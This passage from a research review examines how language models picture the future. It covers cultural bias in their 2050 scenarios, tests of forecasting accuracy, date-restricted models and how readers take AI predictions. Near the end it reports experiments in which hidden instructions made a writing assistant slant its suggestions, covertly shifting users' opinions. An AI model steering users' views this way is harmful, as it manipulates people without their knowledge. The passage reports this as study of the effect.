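|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 10 of 13 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 54 of 80 | 19 of 31 | 6 of 9 |
| Malaysia | 158 of 284 | 45 of 95 | 9 of 21 |
| South Korea | 154 of 241 | No figure | 7 of 15 |
| Japan | No figure | 11 of 16 | 5 of 12 |

The average match fell from 66% for possible futures to 60% for probable and 51% for preferred ones. Letaba and Fanta conclude that choosing a preferred future depends on human values and policy priorities that AI can't fully reproduce.

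The last part of the decline is weaker than it appears from the averages, because each average covers a different set of countries. For the three countries with figures at every stage, the averages are 67%, 57% and 56%, and South Africa's match rose between the probable and preferred stages. The lists of preferred areas are also so short that one more match would raise Botswana's figure by 14 percentage points.

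Letaba and Fanta acknowledge that the reports were probably in GPT-4's training data, which would raise all the scores. Even if they weren't, a high score wouldn't prove that GPT-4's list for Botswana reflected much knowledge of the country, because national technology plans tend to resemble one another. Comparing that list with Malaysia's report would help test this. If the list matched Malaysia's report almost as well as Botswana's, GPT-4 would mostly be producing a list that suits any country.

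### Religion and other missing subjects

The word "religion", including forms such as "religious", appears a total of three times across the 108 descriptions of 2050. The passages describe spirituality adapting to science, a welcome variety of religious and philosophical traditions, and virtual reality increasing empathy between religions. None of the descriptions names an existing religion. Lantta attributes this to a secular Western bias, most likely from the training text, and points out that, according to mainstream forecasts, large populations will remain religious for decades.

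The finding fits the survey comparisons, in which GPT-4o's default answers were closest to Finland's. But people also leave religion out when they write about the future. In a survey of American students cited by Lantta, religion was not among the main themes of their future scenarios, and the students ranked religious groups as the least influential of 13 kinds of actor. Interviews with Finnish students had similar results, and professional futurists have also tended to ignore religion. The models may therefore leave out religion as much because of how people write about the future as because of whose text they learned from. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need descriptions of 2050 by people in more religious countries, such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

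The models' descriptions differ more clearly from people's in mood. In the American and Finnish research, young people were very pessimistic about the world's future, even when they were hopeful about their own lives. The models' descriptions of the whole world were overwhelmingly hopeful. A model that simply copied the expectations of young Americans or Finns would write much bleaker descriptions.

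Post-training is a likely reason, since developers reward pleasant and helpful answers. The training text could also contribute, because organisations own most websites and usually write about the future to promote something. Lantta tested only finished assistants, so the results can't separate these explanations.

Political conflict is largely missing too. The descriptions rarely mention environmental activism, perhaps because technology has already dealt with climate change in most of them. After Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek discussed how AI could help researchers understand life in 2050, the researcher Sarah Pink made a related criticism in How Is AI Changing Science's *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*. She objected that expecting AI to model ways of handling conflict tends to be apolitical and to neglect power relations. How Is AI Changing Science's *LLMs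 Respond to Sarah Pink’s Reflections on the LLM Discussion* (2025) records that the models' task was to discuss research methods, so this is only indirect evidence about how they picture 2050.

### How much changes

A different request produced stories with almost the opposite attitude to change. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examined 11,800 stories generated in the same month, January 2025, by gpt-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Most of the stories follow one plot. The hero lives in or returns to a small town where people have lost touch with their traditions, or where a developer threatens the old buildings. The hero then revives the town by organising a festival or other community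 event.

The stories varied by nationality more in scenery than in plot. The Norwegian stories have fjords, forest spirits and heroines called Freya, a very rare name in Norway today. Twenty of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers contrast the Norwegian stories with the country's best-known folktales, in which Askeladden leaves home, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. In the American stories, 23 titles begin with "The Last Train", and trains stand for a lost past.

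Even a war only partly changed the pattern. Soldiers and army patrols appear in the Palestinian stories, but the characters respond with murals, vigils and olive planting. In the Israeli stories, the conflict is mostly in the background, and the opponents are vaguely described individuals or property developers.

Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from four countries closely and relied on samples and word counts for the rest, so they can't say exactly how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. They found little new after the first ten stories from a country. They suggest that the plot comes from sources like Hallmark films and self-published romances, and that developers' filtering of violent text and later safety training removed much of the conflict. They didn't test these explanations, and they acknowledge that using a single prompt may have caused some of the sameness.

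The stories aren't set in the future, but they show why no single description should be treated as a model's outlook. Two closely related OpenAI models wrote in two genres at about the same time. In one, enhanced humans and space colonies were common, while in the other a village festival was enough to put things right. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that a model's preferences change with the writing task. The two sets of texts still have some things in common, including the value they place on community and how easily people settle their differences.

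Researchers can better test how models handle social change by asking about the past, because they know what happened. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with World Values Survey results for 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. They asked each model how a country's people would split among the possible answers to the cultural map's questions, first without giving a year and then for each survey year.

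The models generally placed countries close to their most recent survey position, but tended to lag several years behind it. They captured only part of the change, and showed movement for some countries that had moved little. They rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country moves one way on the map and then back.

To identify reversals, Daryani and colleagues calculated how straight each country's path was:

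straightness = distance from first to last position / total distance travelled

A country that moves 0.3 units in one direction and then 0.2 units back ends up 0.1 from its starting point after travelling 0.5, so its straightness is 0.2. The researchers counted a path as a possible reversal only if the whole uncertainty range for its straightness was below 0.5. Seven of the 40 countries qualified, so the finding about reversals rests on few cases.

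A model that understates past reversals in values may also leave out reversals when it writes about 2050, and instead continue a general trend towards secular and self-expression values. That would help explain why religion is so rare in Lantta's descriptions. But Daryani and colleagues asked about past and present values, and they used newer models.

### Differences between developers and languages

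DeepSeek comes from a Chinese company, but its descriptions of 2050 treat mindfulness and wellness in much the same way as those of the American models, ChatGPT and Gemini. Holistic spirituality appeared in more of its descriptions (20 of 36, compared with 17 for ChatGPT and 11 for Gemini), but none of DeepSeek's mentioned an actual Chinese medical or spiritual practice. Lantta attributes the similarity to shared English training text, though the English prompts are another possible reason.

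Gemini differed most from the others. Themes appeared 78 times in its descriptions, compared with 130 for DeepSeek and 139 for ChatGPT, and only one of its 36 descriptions included traditional culture or religion. Lantta calls it the transhumanist model because transhumanism made up 27% of its theme appearances, an unusually large share. However, transhumanism appeared in more of ChatGPT's descriptions (26) than Gemini's (21). Gemini also wrote the shortest answers, which left less room for anything beyond technology.

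Models also default to a Western view when they describe the present. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, asked three leading models to describe and score cities. The models' responses to a neutral prompt were closer to those they gave from a European or North American point of view than to those they gave from other regions' points of view. Prompting for a particular region brought the descriptions closer to those written by people there, but they were still less varied than what people wrote. A model asked to describe a city in 2050 would presumably start from the same default.

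*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) varied the language instead and measured how much weight models give to the future. English speakers normally mark the future ("I will go tomorrow"), while German, Danish and Finnish speakers can use the present tense ("I go tomorrow"). Earlier research had found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead.

To see whether models show the same pattern, Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. (The tokens were an imaginary currency.) They used 63 combinations of delay and interest rate in each of 22 languages. From GPT-4's choices they estimated a yearly discount rate δ, which sets the present value of a reward r that arrives in d months:

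value = r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

If δ is 1, a reward a year away is worth half its amount today. A higher δ means less patience.

| | Languages that can leave the future unmarked (10) | Languages that normally mark it (12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, choice only | 1.72–1.95 | 1.95–2.21 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 1.21–1.37 | 1.30–1.47 |

These 95% confidence intervals are in the predicted order, but the first two touch and the second two overlap. Differences within the groups were large, and the order of the languages depended heavily on the model and on whether it explained its choice. The differences between groups could also have causes other than grammar, because four of the ten languages in the first group are Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose speakers have much in common besides the way they use verbs.

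GPT-4 discounted future rewards much more steeply than Danes had in earlier experiments. Its choices in Danish, with rewards in Danish kroner, implied a yearly discount rate of about 129%, compared with 25% and 28% for the Danes. At those rates, 1,000 kroner a year from now is worth roughly 790 kroner today to the Danes, but about 440 by GPT-4's choices. GPT-3.5's choices didn't change with the interest rate. So a model may reproduce a small difference between groups of languages while its choices remain far from those of the people who speak them.

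### An experiment that is still missing

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, trained a model on one country's text and then asked it about the future. Susaiyah and colleagues trained models on particular texts, and Waight and colleagues trained them on Chinese news, but neither team asked the models to describe the future. Researchers could run this experiment by further training separate copies of one base model, each on text from one of two countries, and giving all the copies the same prompts about 2050.

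Comparing BLOOM with BLUUMI, the version that Luukkonen and colleagues adapted to Finnish, could help test whether training on a country's text changes how a model describes the future. BLUUMI is available for anyone to download, according to TurkuNLP's *FinGPT-3*. If both models continued the same English openings about 2050, the differences would show what the extra training changed. But any further training might change how a model describes the future, so a convincing test also needs a copy of BLOOM trained on another country's text.

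The prompts' language also has to stay constant. According to MIT Sloan, "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI" tested GPT and ERNIE with the same questions in English and Chinese, and telling a model to take the role of a Chinese person shifted its English answers towards its Chinese ones. Prompts that differ in language or mention a nationality could therefore produce differences unrelated to the added text.

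Brazil and Portugal would be a good pair to compare, because researchers could use Portuguese for both the training and the prompts. They would have to cut the Brazilian collection down to the size of the one from Portugal and match the two for date and type of source. Otherwise they might be comparing forum posts with newspapers. Training two models for each country, on different samples of its text, would show how much the results vary when the country stays the same.

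The base models would continue openings such as "By 2050, most families will" for expected futures and "The best thing that could happen by 2050 is" for preferred ones. Each text should start in a new context, since asking for another future in the same context makes later answers depend on earlier ones.

The experiment would also need many more texts than Lantta had for each model. Suppose pensions come up in 30% of one model's texts and 20% of the other's. With n texts from each model, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

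√(0.30 × 0.70 / n + 0.20 × 0.80 / n)

With 36 texts from each, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. It falls to about 3 points with 400 texts from each, so a 10-point difference would be hard to explain by chance.

Readers from both countries who don't know which model wrote a text could then record which subjects it raises and, separately, what position it takes on them. Beforehand, the researchers should count those subjects in the training text and predict the differences. If pensions are twice as common in the Portuguese collection as in the other, they should also come up more often in the Portuguese copies' descriptions of 2050. A prediction is necessary because many answers in Choenni and colleagues' experiment changed for no clear reason.

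Giving every copy the same post-training and repeating the test would show how much of a national difference reaches an assistant's users. If the base models differed but the assistants all wrote about ethical AI and mindfulness, post-training would probably explain why Lantta's three models sounded so alike. Finally, the researchers could give the same openings to samples of Brazilians and Portuguese and compare their answers with what the copies wrote.

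## Whether text learned from a population can predict what will happen

If researchers ran that experiment and the Portuguese copies brought up pensions twice as often as the Brazilian ones, they would learn something about what people in the two countries write, but not whether pensions will be a bigger problem in Portugal in 2050. To judge a model's output as a prediction, researchers have to compare it with what happened later. The few studies that have done this with a population's views mostly cover American attitudes, usually over a few years.

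### How often people mention an event, expect it and see it happen

If a model tuned on one country's web text completes "By 2050 our country will" 100 times and 30 of the completions mention population decline, that 30% estimates how often such text raises the subject after those words. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability of decline. The table compares this frequency with two other quantities, using invented figures for the same country.

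| Quantity | Value | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the text mentions decline | 30% | Count the model's completions |
| Share of adults who expect decline | 75% | Ask a representative sample |
| Chance that the population will decline | 95% | Project births, deaths and migration, then check in 2050 |

These figures don't contradict one another. A short completion has room for about one subject, so many of the other 70 could reflect the writing of people who take the decline for granted and worry more about hospitals. Hardly anyone writes that the country will still have winters, although it almost certainly will. War might appear in 20 completions even if few people expect one, because frightening events attract attention. Some of the 30 completions that mention the decline might say that the country will have stopped it.

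Generating more completions would make the 30% more precise, but it would still be an estimate of what the text mentions.

A narrower opening, such as "In 2050, compared with today, our population will be", gets closer to people's expectations, because most completions will contain "larger" or "smaller". The split between the two answers still reflects only the people who write, in proportion to how much they write. To turn their expectations into a probability, a forecaster would also need evidence that such expectations usually come true.

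### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a probability given to a defined event that can later be checked. "Our country will struggle with population decline" is too vague to check, but "the statistics office will report fewer residents for 2050 than for 2026" would do. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the population declines and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

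If the true chance of an event is q, the score that a forecaster can expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it. The second is zero only if p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), a football-forecasting benchmark, gives this as the reason researchers generally prefer such scoring rules. In the example, where q is 0.95, a forecast of 95% has an expected score of about 0.05. The 30% from the completions has an expected score of 0.47, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%.

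A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions and compare the average with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change.

### Predicting how Americans would divide over COVID-19

Text about old disputes can help predict the sides people will take in a new one. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) simulated how American liberals and conservatives would react to COVID-19, using a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic.

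Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either a strong liberal who voted for Clinton or a strong conservative who voted for Trump. It then briefly described COVID-19, named an issue such as compulsory face masks, and ended mid-sentence with words like "I believe this is a". The researchers wrote 179 wordings covering 49 issues and generated 500 completions for each wording with each speaker, or 179,000 in total. Software scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to one phrase or the other in a pair such as "good idea" and "bad idea". A prediction counted as correct if the gap between liberals and conservatives was in the same direction as in surveys taken during the pandemic.

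GPT-3 predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases, against 50% expected from guessing. It correctly predicted that liberals would be more willing to be vaccinated, wear masks and close bars. But it also predicted that conservatives would be more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination to board a plane, and more afraid of the virus. When the researchers asked for reasons, the simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while some simulated liberals were calm because they trusted scientists to deal with it.

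Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may reveal a course history could have taken but didn't. They may be right, but this reading makes the method hard to prove wrong, because a correct prediction counts as evidence that the reaction was foreseeable and a wrong one can count as a plausible alternative.

It is also debatable how impressive 84% is. Research in political psychology gave reasons to expect the opposite division. It links conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. However, a simple rule that liberals favour government health measures would probably have done about as well as GPT-3, and would have been right about proof of vaccination. The study's significance tests compare the model only with chance.

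The prompts also contained a lot of hindsight. They stated that there was a pandemic, that it was one of the biggest political issues and that people disagreed about masks. Nobody would have known to ask about this in October 2019. GPT-3 predicted which party would take which side once masks had become political, but it did not predict the pandemic or that masks would become political.

A model that is given an article's subject may still predict poorly how people will write about it. In *The COVID That Wasn't*, Hamilton (2022) gave a model trained before 2020 the headlines of real pandemic articles and had it write the rest. The model's articles were considerably more negative about COVID-19 and less focused on international politics than 5,082 articles that Canada's CBC News published between January and May 2020.

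### Filling gaps in a survey

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) fine-tuned language models on answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. Their data covered 68,846 people and 3,110 questions, with each answer reduced to positive or negative. The model combined the wording of a question with learned descriptions of the respondent's beliefs and of the survey year. Kim and Lee hid some answers and tested whether the model could recover them.

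The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive answer than to a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. These are the results for the best model, Alpaca-7b.

| What the researchers hid | AUC for individuals | Correlation with national results | National results predicted within 3 points |
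|---|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 0.87 | 0.99 | About half |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.86 | 0.98 | About half |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.73 | 0.67 | About 12% |

The result for missing years seems the most relevant to forecasting, but filling in a missing year is easier than predicting a future one. The model had the same people's answers to other questions from the missing year, and usually answers to the missing question from other years. A model predicting answers in 2050 would have no answers from that year to use.

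Alpaca was also trained on a large amount of recent text before it was trained on the survey, and that text may have included reports of the trends that the researchers had hidden. But matrix factorisation, a statistical method that uses only the pattern of survey answers, scored 0.80 for missing years and 0.85 for missing individual answers without access to any such reports. So most of Alpaca's accuracy came from the survey data, and its knowledge of language and anything it had memorised added fairly little.

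A completely new question is a better test of whether a model can infer a population's opinions. On such questions the model did clearly better than guessing, but Kim and Lee advise against using its predictions to estimate trends or make important decisions. Their best models were also less accurate for people of low socioeconomic status, racial minorities and people without a party, so predictions could be more accurate for the whole country than for these groups.

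### Forecasting a change in attitudes

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) used the same survey to test real forecasts. A GPT-3.5 model received the results for 16 questions up to 2010 and predicted the results for 2024. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when assuming no change after 2010. The model generally predicted too little change. For example, it predicted that 46% of Americans would support abortion for any reason, but 60% did.

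The model had to predict much less than the 14 years between 2010 and 2024, because its training text ran to September 2021. As Ghenis acknowledges, that text could have covered most of the changes the model was supposed to predict.

In a cleaner test, Ghenis asked GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to predict the survey's 2024 results. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69%, but the actual figure was 55%. Adding the previous three years' rise to the 2021 figure would have given 67%, so the model mostly continued the trend. Assuming no change since 2021 would have halved the error, from 14 points to 7.

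Part of the fall may be due to the survey's move from interviews to web forms, since people may answer sensitive questions differently online. Even so, a model that continues trends will miss reversals. Daryani and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models when they asked them about past changes in values.

GPT-4o's ranges were also too narrow. Its 80% ranges contained the true result only 59% of the time on a group of 17 questions, so Ghenis widened them before making long-term forecasts. For 2050, GPT-4o predicted that 80% of Americans would favour legal marijuana, with a range from 57% to an impossible 103%. Nobody has yet been able to check a model's forecast of attitudes 25 years ahead.

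### Models restricted to text from before a given date

Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned in training about an outcome doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were given this instruction. A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before the event.

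TimeMachineGPT, released in 2024, was an early series of language models trained only on text from before a set date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced a larger series of twelve models, each trained from scratch with a different yearly cutoff between 2013 and 2024. The same cutoffs applied to the examples used to teach the models to follow instructions, since a single example about a later event could reveal its outcome. To check whether later information had leaked into the training data, the developers measured how well each model predicted text from different years, and found a clear change at its cutoff.

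Keeping later facts out of training data is difficult even with very old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a cutoff of 1930 that correctly named who was American president in 1936, and another, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that wrote "Digitized by Google". It is harder with web pages because their dates are often missing or wrong, and site owners can edit an old page without changing its date.

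Researchers can also use date-restricted models to measure how much an ordinary model's success depends on memory. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Models that couldn't have known the answer still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, using general associations with dates and periods. A modern model could therefore score 0.64 on such questions without remembering anything, although most of the modern models in the study did recall which years had strong growth.

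The main disadvantage of these models is their small size. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes its own models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound. A larger model trained on the same text might predict more accurately.

The natural test for national text would be to train one model on each of two countries' writing up to, say, 2015 and compare both models' predictions with later surveys in both countries. If each model predicted its own country's changes better than the other country's, each country's text must have contained some information specific to that country's future attitudes. None of the studies described here ran this test.

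### What event-forecasting systems add

AI systems built to predict events now do about as well as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest from Metaculus, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system. A year earlier, the professional team had led by 20 points.

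Results on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, are similar. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top systems. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, when participants worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. The Metaculus comparison avoids that problem because both sides answered the same current questions.

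These systems start from language models, but most of what makes them accurate isn't in the training text. They begin with a question that has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. They then search for current information, often over several rounds, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. (de Neufville works with the company that built it.)

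About half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event, and many models receive the platform's current estimate in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the benchmark's own basic models with and without that estimate, using a scale where higher is better. The comparison gives some idea of how well models forecast without it.

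| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 |
| Basic models without the platform's estimate | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the estimate | 68.1 |
| Copying the estimate unchanged | 70.9 |

Without the estimate or any news, the models did barely better than someone who answered 50% to everything. When given the estimate, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries from all kinds of forecasters, including the far more elaborate systems, 442 scored significantly worse than the estimate they had received, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found that four leading models with web search also failed to beat the betting market's Brier score over 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The four models picked the same favourite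 in 92% of the matches, so asking several models doesn't always provide independent opinions.

Most successful systems also average a number of forecasts and then correct the result using past questions. A common correction, Platt scaling, is

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

where log-odds means log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are the values that would have made earlier forecasts most accurate. If a system has been too cautious, a might be 1.6 and b zero. A forecast of 70% then becomes about 80%, and one of 10% becomes about 3%. On Metaculus, this kind of correction improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

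The 30 completions about population decline can't be corrected this way. Learning how a count of mentions relates to the chance of an event would take hundreds of earlier counts of the same kind, each paired with a known outcome. Those outcomes don't exist yet for statements about the distant future. Event-forecasting systems have the same problem, since their track record comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

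Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models also did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does) in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Alexander adds that both people and AI systems keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

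### Which questions national text can help answer

A model tuned on a country's text is most useful for questions about the people who wrote that text. The examples below are for a model trained on Finnish web text.

| Question | What the model can contribute |
|---|---|
| What do Finns bring up when they write about 2050? | A direct estimate for those who write online |
| How many Finns expect the population to shrink? | A rough guess that a survey should check |
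| Who would oppose a new tax on meat? | The likely sides and their arguments |
| Will most Finns support nuclear power in 2035? | A continuation of the trend, which could miss a reversal |
| Will Finland's population be smaller in 2050? | Little beyond projections that it has read |
| Will Finland be at war in 2050? | People's fears, but no reliable probability |

The question about the meat tax is similar to the COVID-19 questions that GPT-3 answered fairly well. But that evidence comes from the United States, where two parties divide opinion consistently on many issues. Finland has more parties and coalition governments, so it may be harder to predict who will take which side.

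The row about population needs a qualification, because national text includes experts' work as well as public opinion. If the model was trained on text containing the statistics office's projection, it may reproduce it accurately, and the projection may be very good. But the projection's value comes from the statisticians' data and methods, and readers would do better to consult the original, which gives its assumptions and date.

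People's expectations can also affect what happens. If many young Finns expect to be worse off than their parents, some may have fewer children or move abroad, so text about their worries could help a demographer decide what to investigate. To predict the number of births, the demographer would still need to know how often people act on such worries, which the text is unlikely to reveal.

Predicting Finland's decision to join NATO would have meant predicting both whether Russia would invade Ukraine and how Finns would react. A model trained only on older Finnish text would probably have missed the swing in opinion after the invasion. It might have done better if asked how Finns would react to Russia invading a neighbouring country, since Finnish politicians had for years described membership as an option to keep open. Estimating the chance of that invasion would have required evidence about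 Russia's army and its leaders' intentions, and there was very little of that evidence in Finns' opinions of NATO.

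## How readers take model-written futures, and how to read them

A description of 2050 can change readers' minds decades before anyone can check it. Apparently no one has measured this effect for descriptions of a country's future. The closest research consists of two kinds of experiment, one testing whether a slanted writing assistant shifts its users' opinions and the other testing whether people believe a prediction because they think an AI system made it.

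### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply, on an imitation Reddit page, to a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, or ignore it and keep typing.

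Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as those who wrote alone. Their stated opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were about a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect.

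Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the suggestions. The slant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes writing, though about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds. Only 10% of participants whose views matched the suggestions recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views the suggestions contradicted.

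Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. A model trained on national-language web text would usually have a weaker slant that varies by subject. The researchers also didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they couldn't measure how much any one person's opinion changed. Random assignment does make it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start.

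*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports a stronger test with 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the second, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the slanted assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and people without it didn't (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

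In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, the assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggestions. A third group saw the same arguments as a fixed list before they started writing, and their opinions changed less. If this also holds for writing about the future, someone who drafts a vision of 2050 with a model is more exposed to its slant than someone who reads a vision the model has already written.

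Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether before or after the task. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Labels may not help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which some policy messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. A note under a scenario saying that it reflects Finnish web text would be honest, but this evidence suggests it wouldn't protect readers much. Both writing studies measured opinions soon after the task, so the shifts may have faded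 within weeks.

### Believing a prediction because an AI made it

People will accept invented predictions about themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play an investment game. They then gave each person made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. People who received good news rated the validity of the AI predictions at about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones.

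Bad news lowered the validity score by 1.19 points, whatever the source. The descriptions of 2050 that Lantta collected were overwhelmingly hopeful, which may make them easier to believe. But a country's future is a different subject from a person's own investments, and people may be less receptive to flattery about their country.

Believing in AI prediction can also cost people money. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Since the prediction was already final, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only B. But 41 of 100 people took only B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in it. Over the first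 two studies, mentioning an AI prediction made the odds of giving up the dollar 3.39 times as high, although no AI system had actually made a prediction.

In a later study with five rounds, one group found Box B empty every time, and 30.6% of that group still took only that box in the last round. The accuracy of the supposed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the rounds because people changed what they did. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, although people who kept finding Box B empty had a good financial reason to start taking both.

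These findings don't show that people trust AI more than experts. When Naito and Shirado used everyday stories, such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed people identical records of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next attempt succeeding. Some participants thought the records were an AI model's stock predictions, others a person's, and others dice rolls. Compared with a mostly unsuccessful record, a mostly successful one raised the share who counted on the next success by 61 percentage points for a person, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The difference between the person and the AI was statistically significant in only one of the two tests.

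Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found more distrust. In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, people changed their expectations about stock returns less when the analyst had used AI, because they considered the forecast less credible. So readers will probably take a model's statement about 2050 roughly as seriously as a human forecaster's, perhaps a little less. That is still too seriously if the statement only repeats what Finnish forum users worry about. The stock predictions in these studies could prove right or wrong within days, but readers have no such record for judging predictions about 2050.

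### What foresight workshops have measured

Organisations use foresight workshops to prepare for several possible futures, usually by discussing written scenarios. A language model can write in seconds the kind of scenario that takes experts weeks.

The Time Machine, a tool built on GPT-4, wrote 198 scenarios in six workshops with 222 participants, most of them from health and social care. Each group proposed a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and the tool turned these into a story. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the scenario had caused debate and whether it had contributed new ideas. On debate, 47% of the answers were yes in the first workshop and between 73% and 94% in the other five. On new ideas, the figures ranged from 50% to 100%.

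The developers changed the prompt, the type of hypothesis and the kind of participant between workshops, so the figures don't show what made the later scenarios more useful. They also had no scenarios by human writers for comparison. Most importantly, neither question was about accuracy, and a scenario can start a good argument because it is obviously wrong. Participants did complain that the scenarios were too optimistic about technology, much like the descriptions of 2050 that Lantta collected. The developers added settings for location and level of optimism, with mixed results.

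*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a one-day workshop on recycling for the Swedish municipality of Borås. Ten managers in two groups chose a direction for each of several trends, such as high or low energy prices. While the managers listened to a presentation, the facilitators used ChatGPT to turn each group's choices into a scenario set in 2045. Six managers answered a survey afterwards and tended to agree that helping to create a scenario gave them a sense of ownership over it and that ChatGPT had added value.

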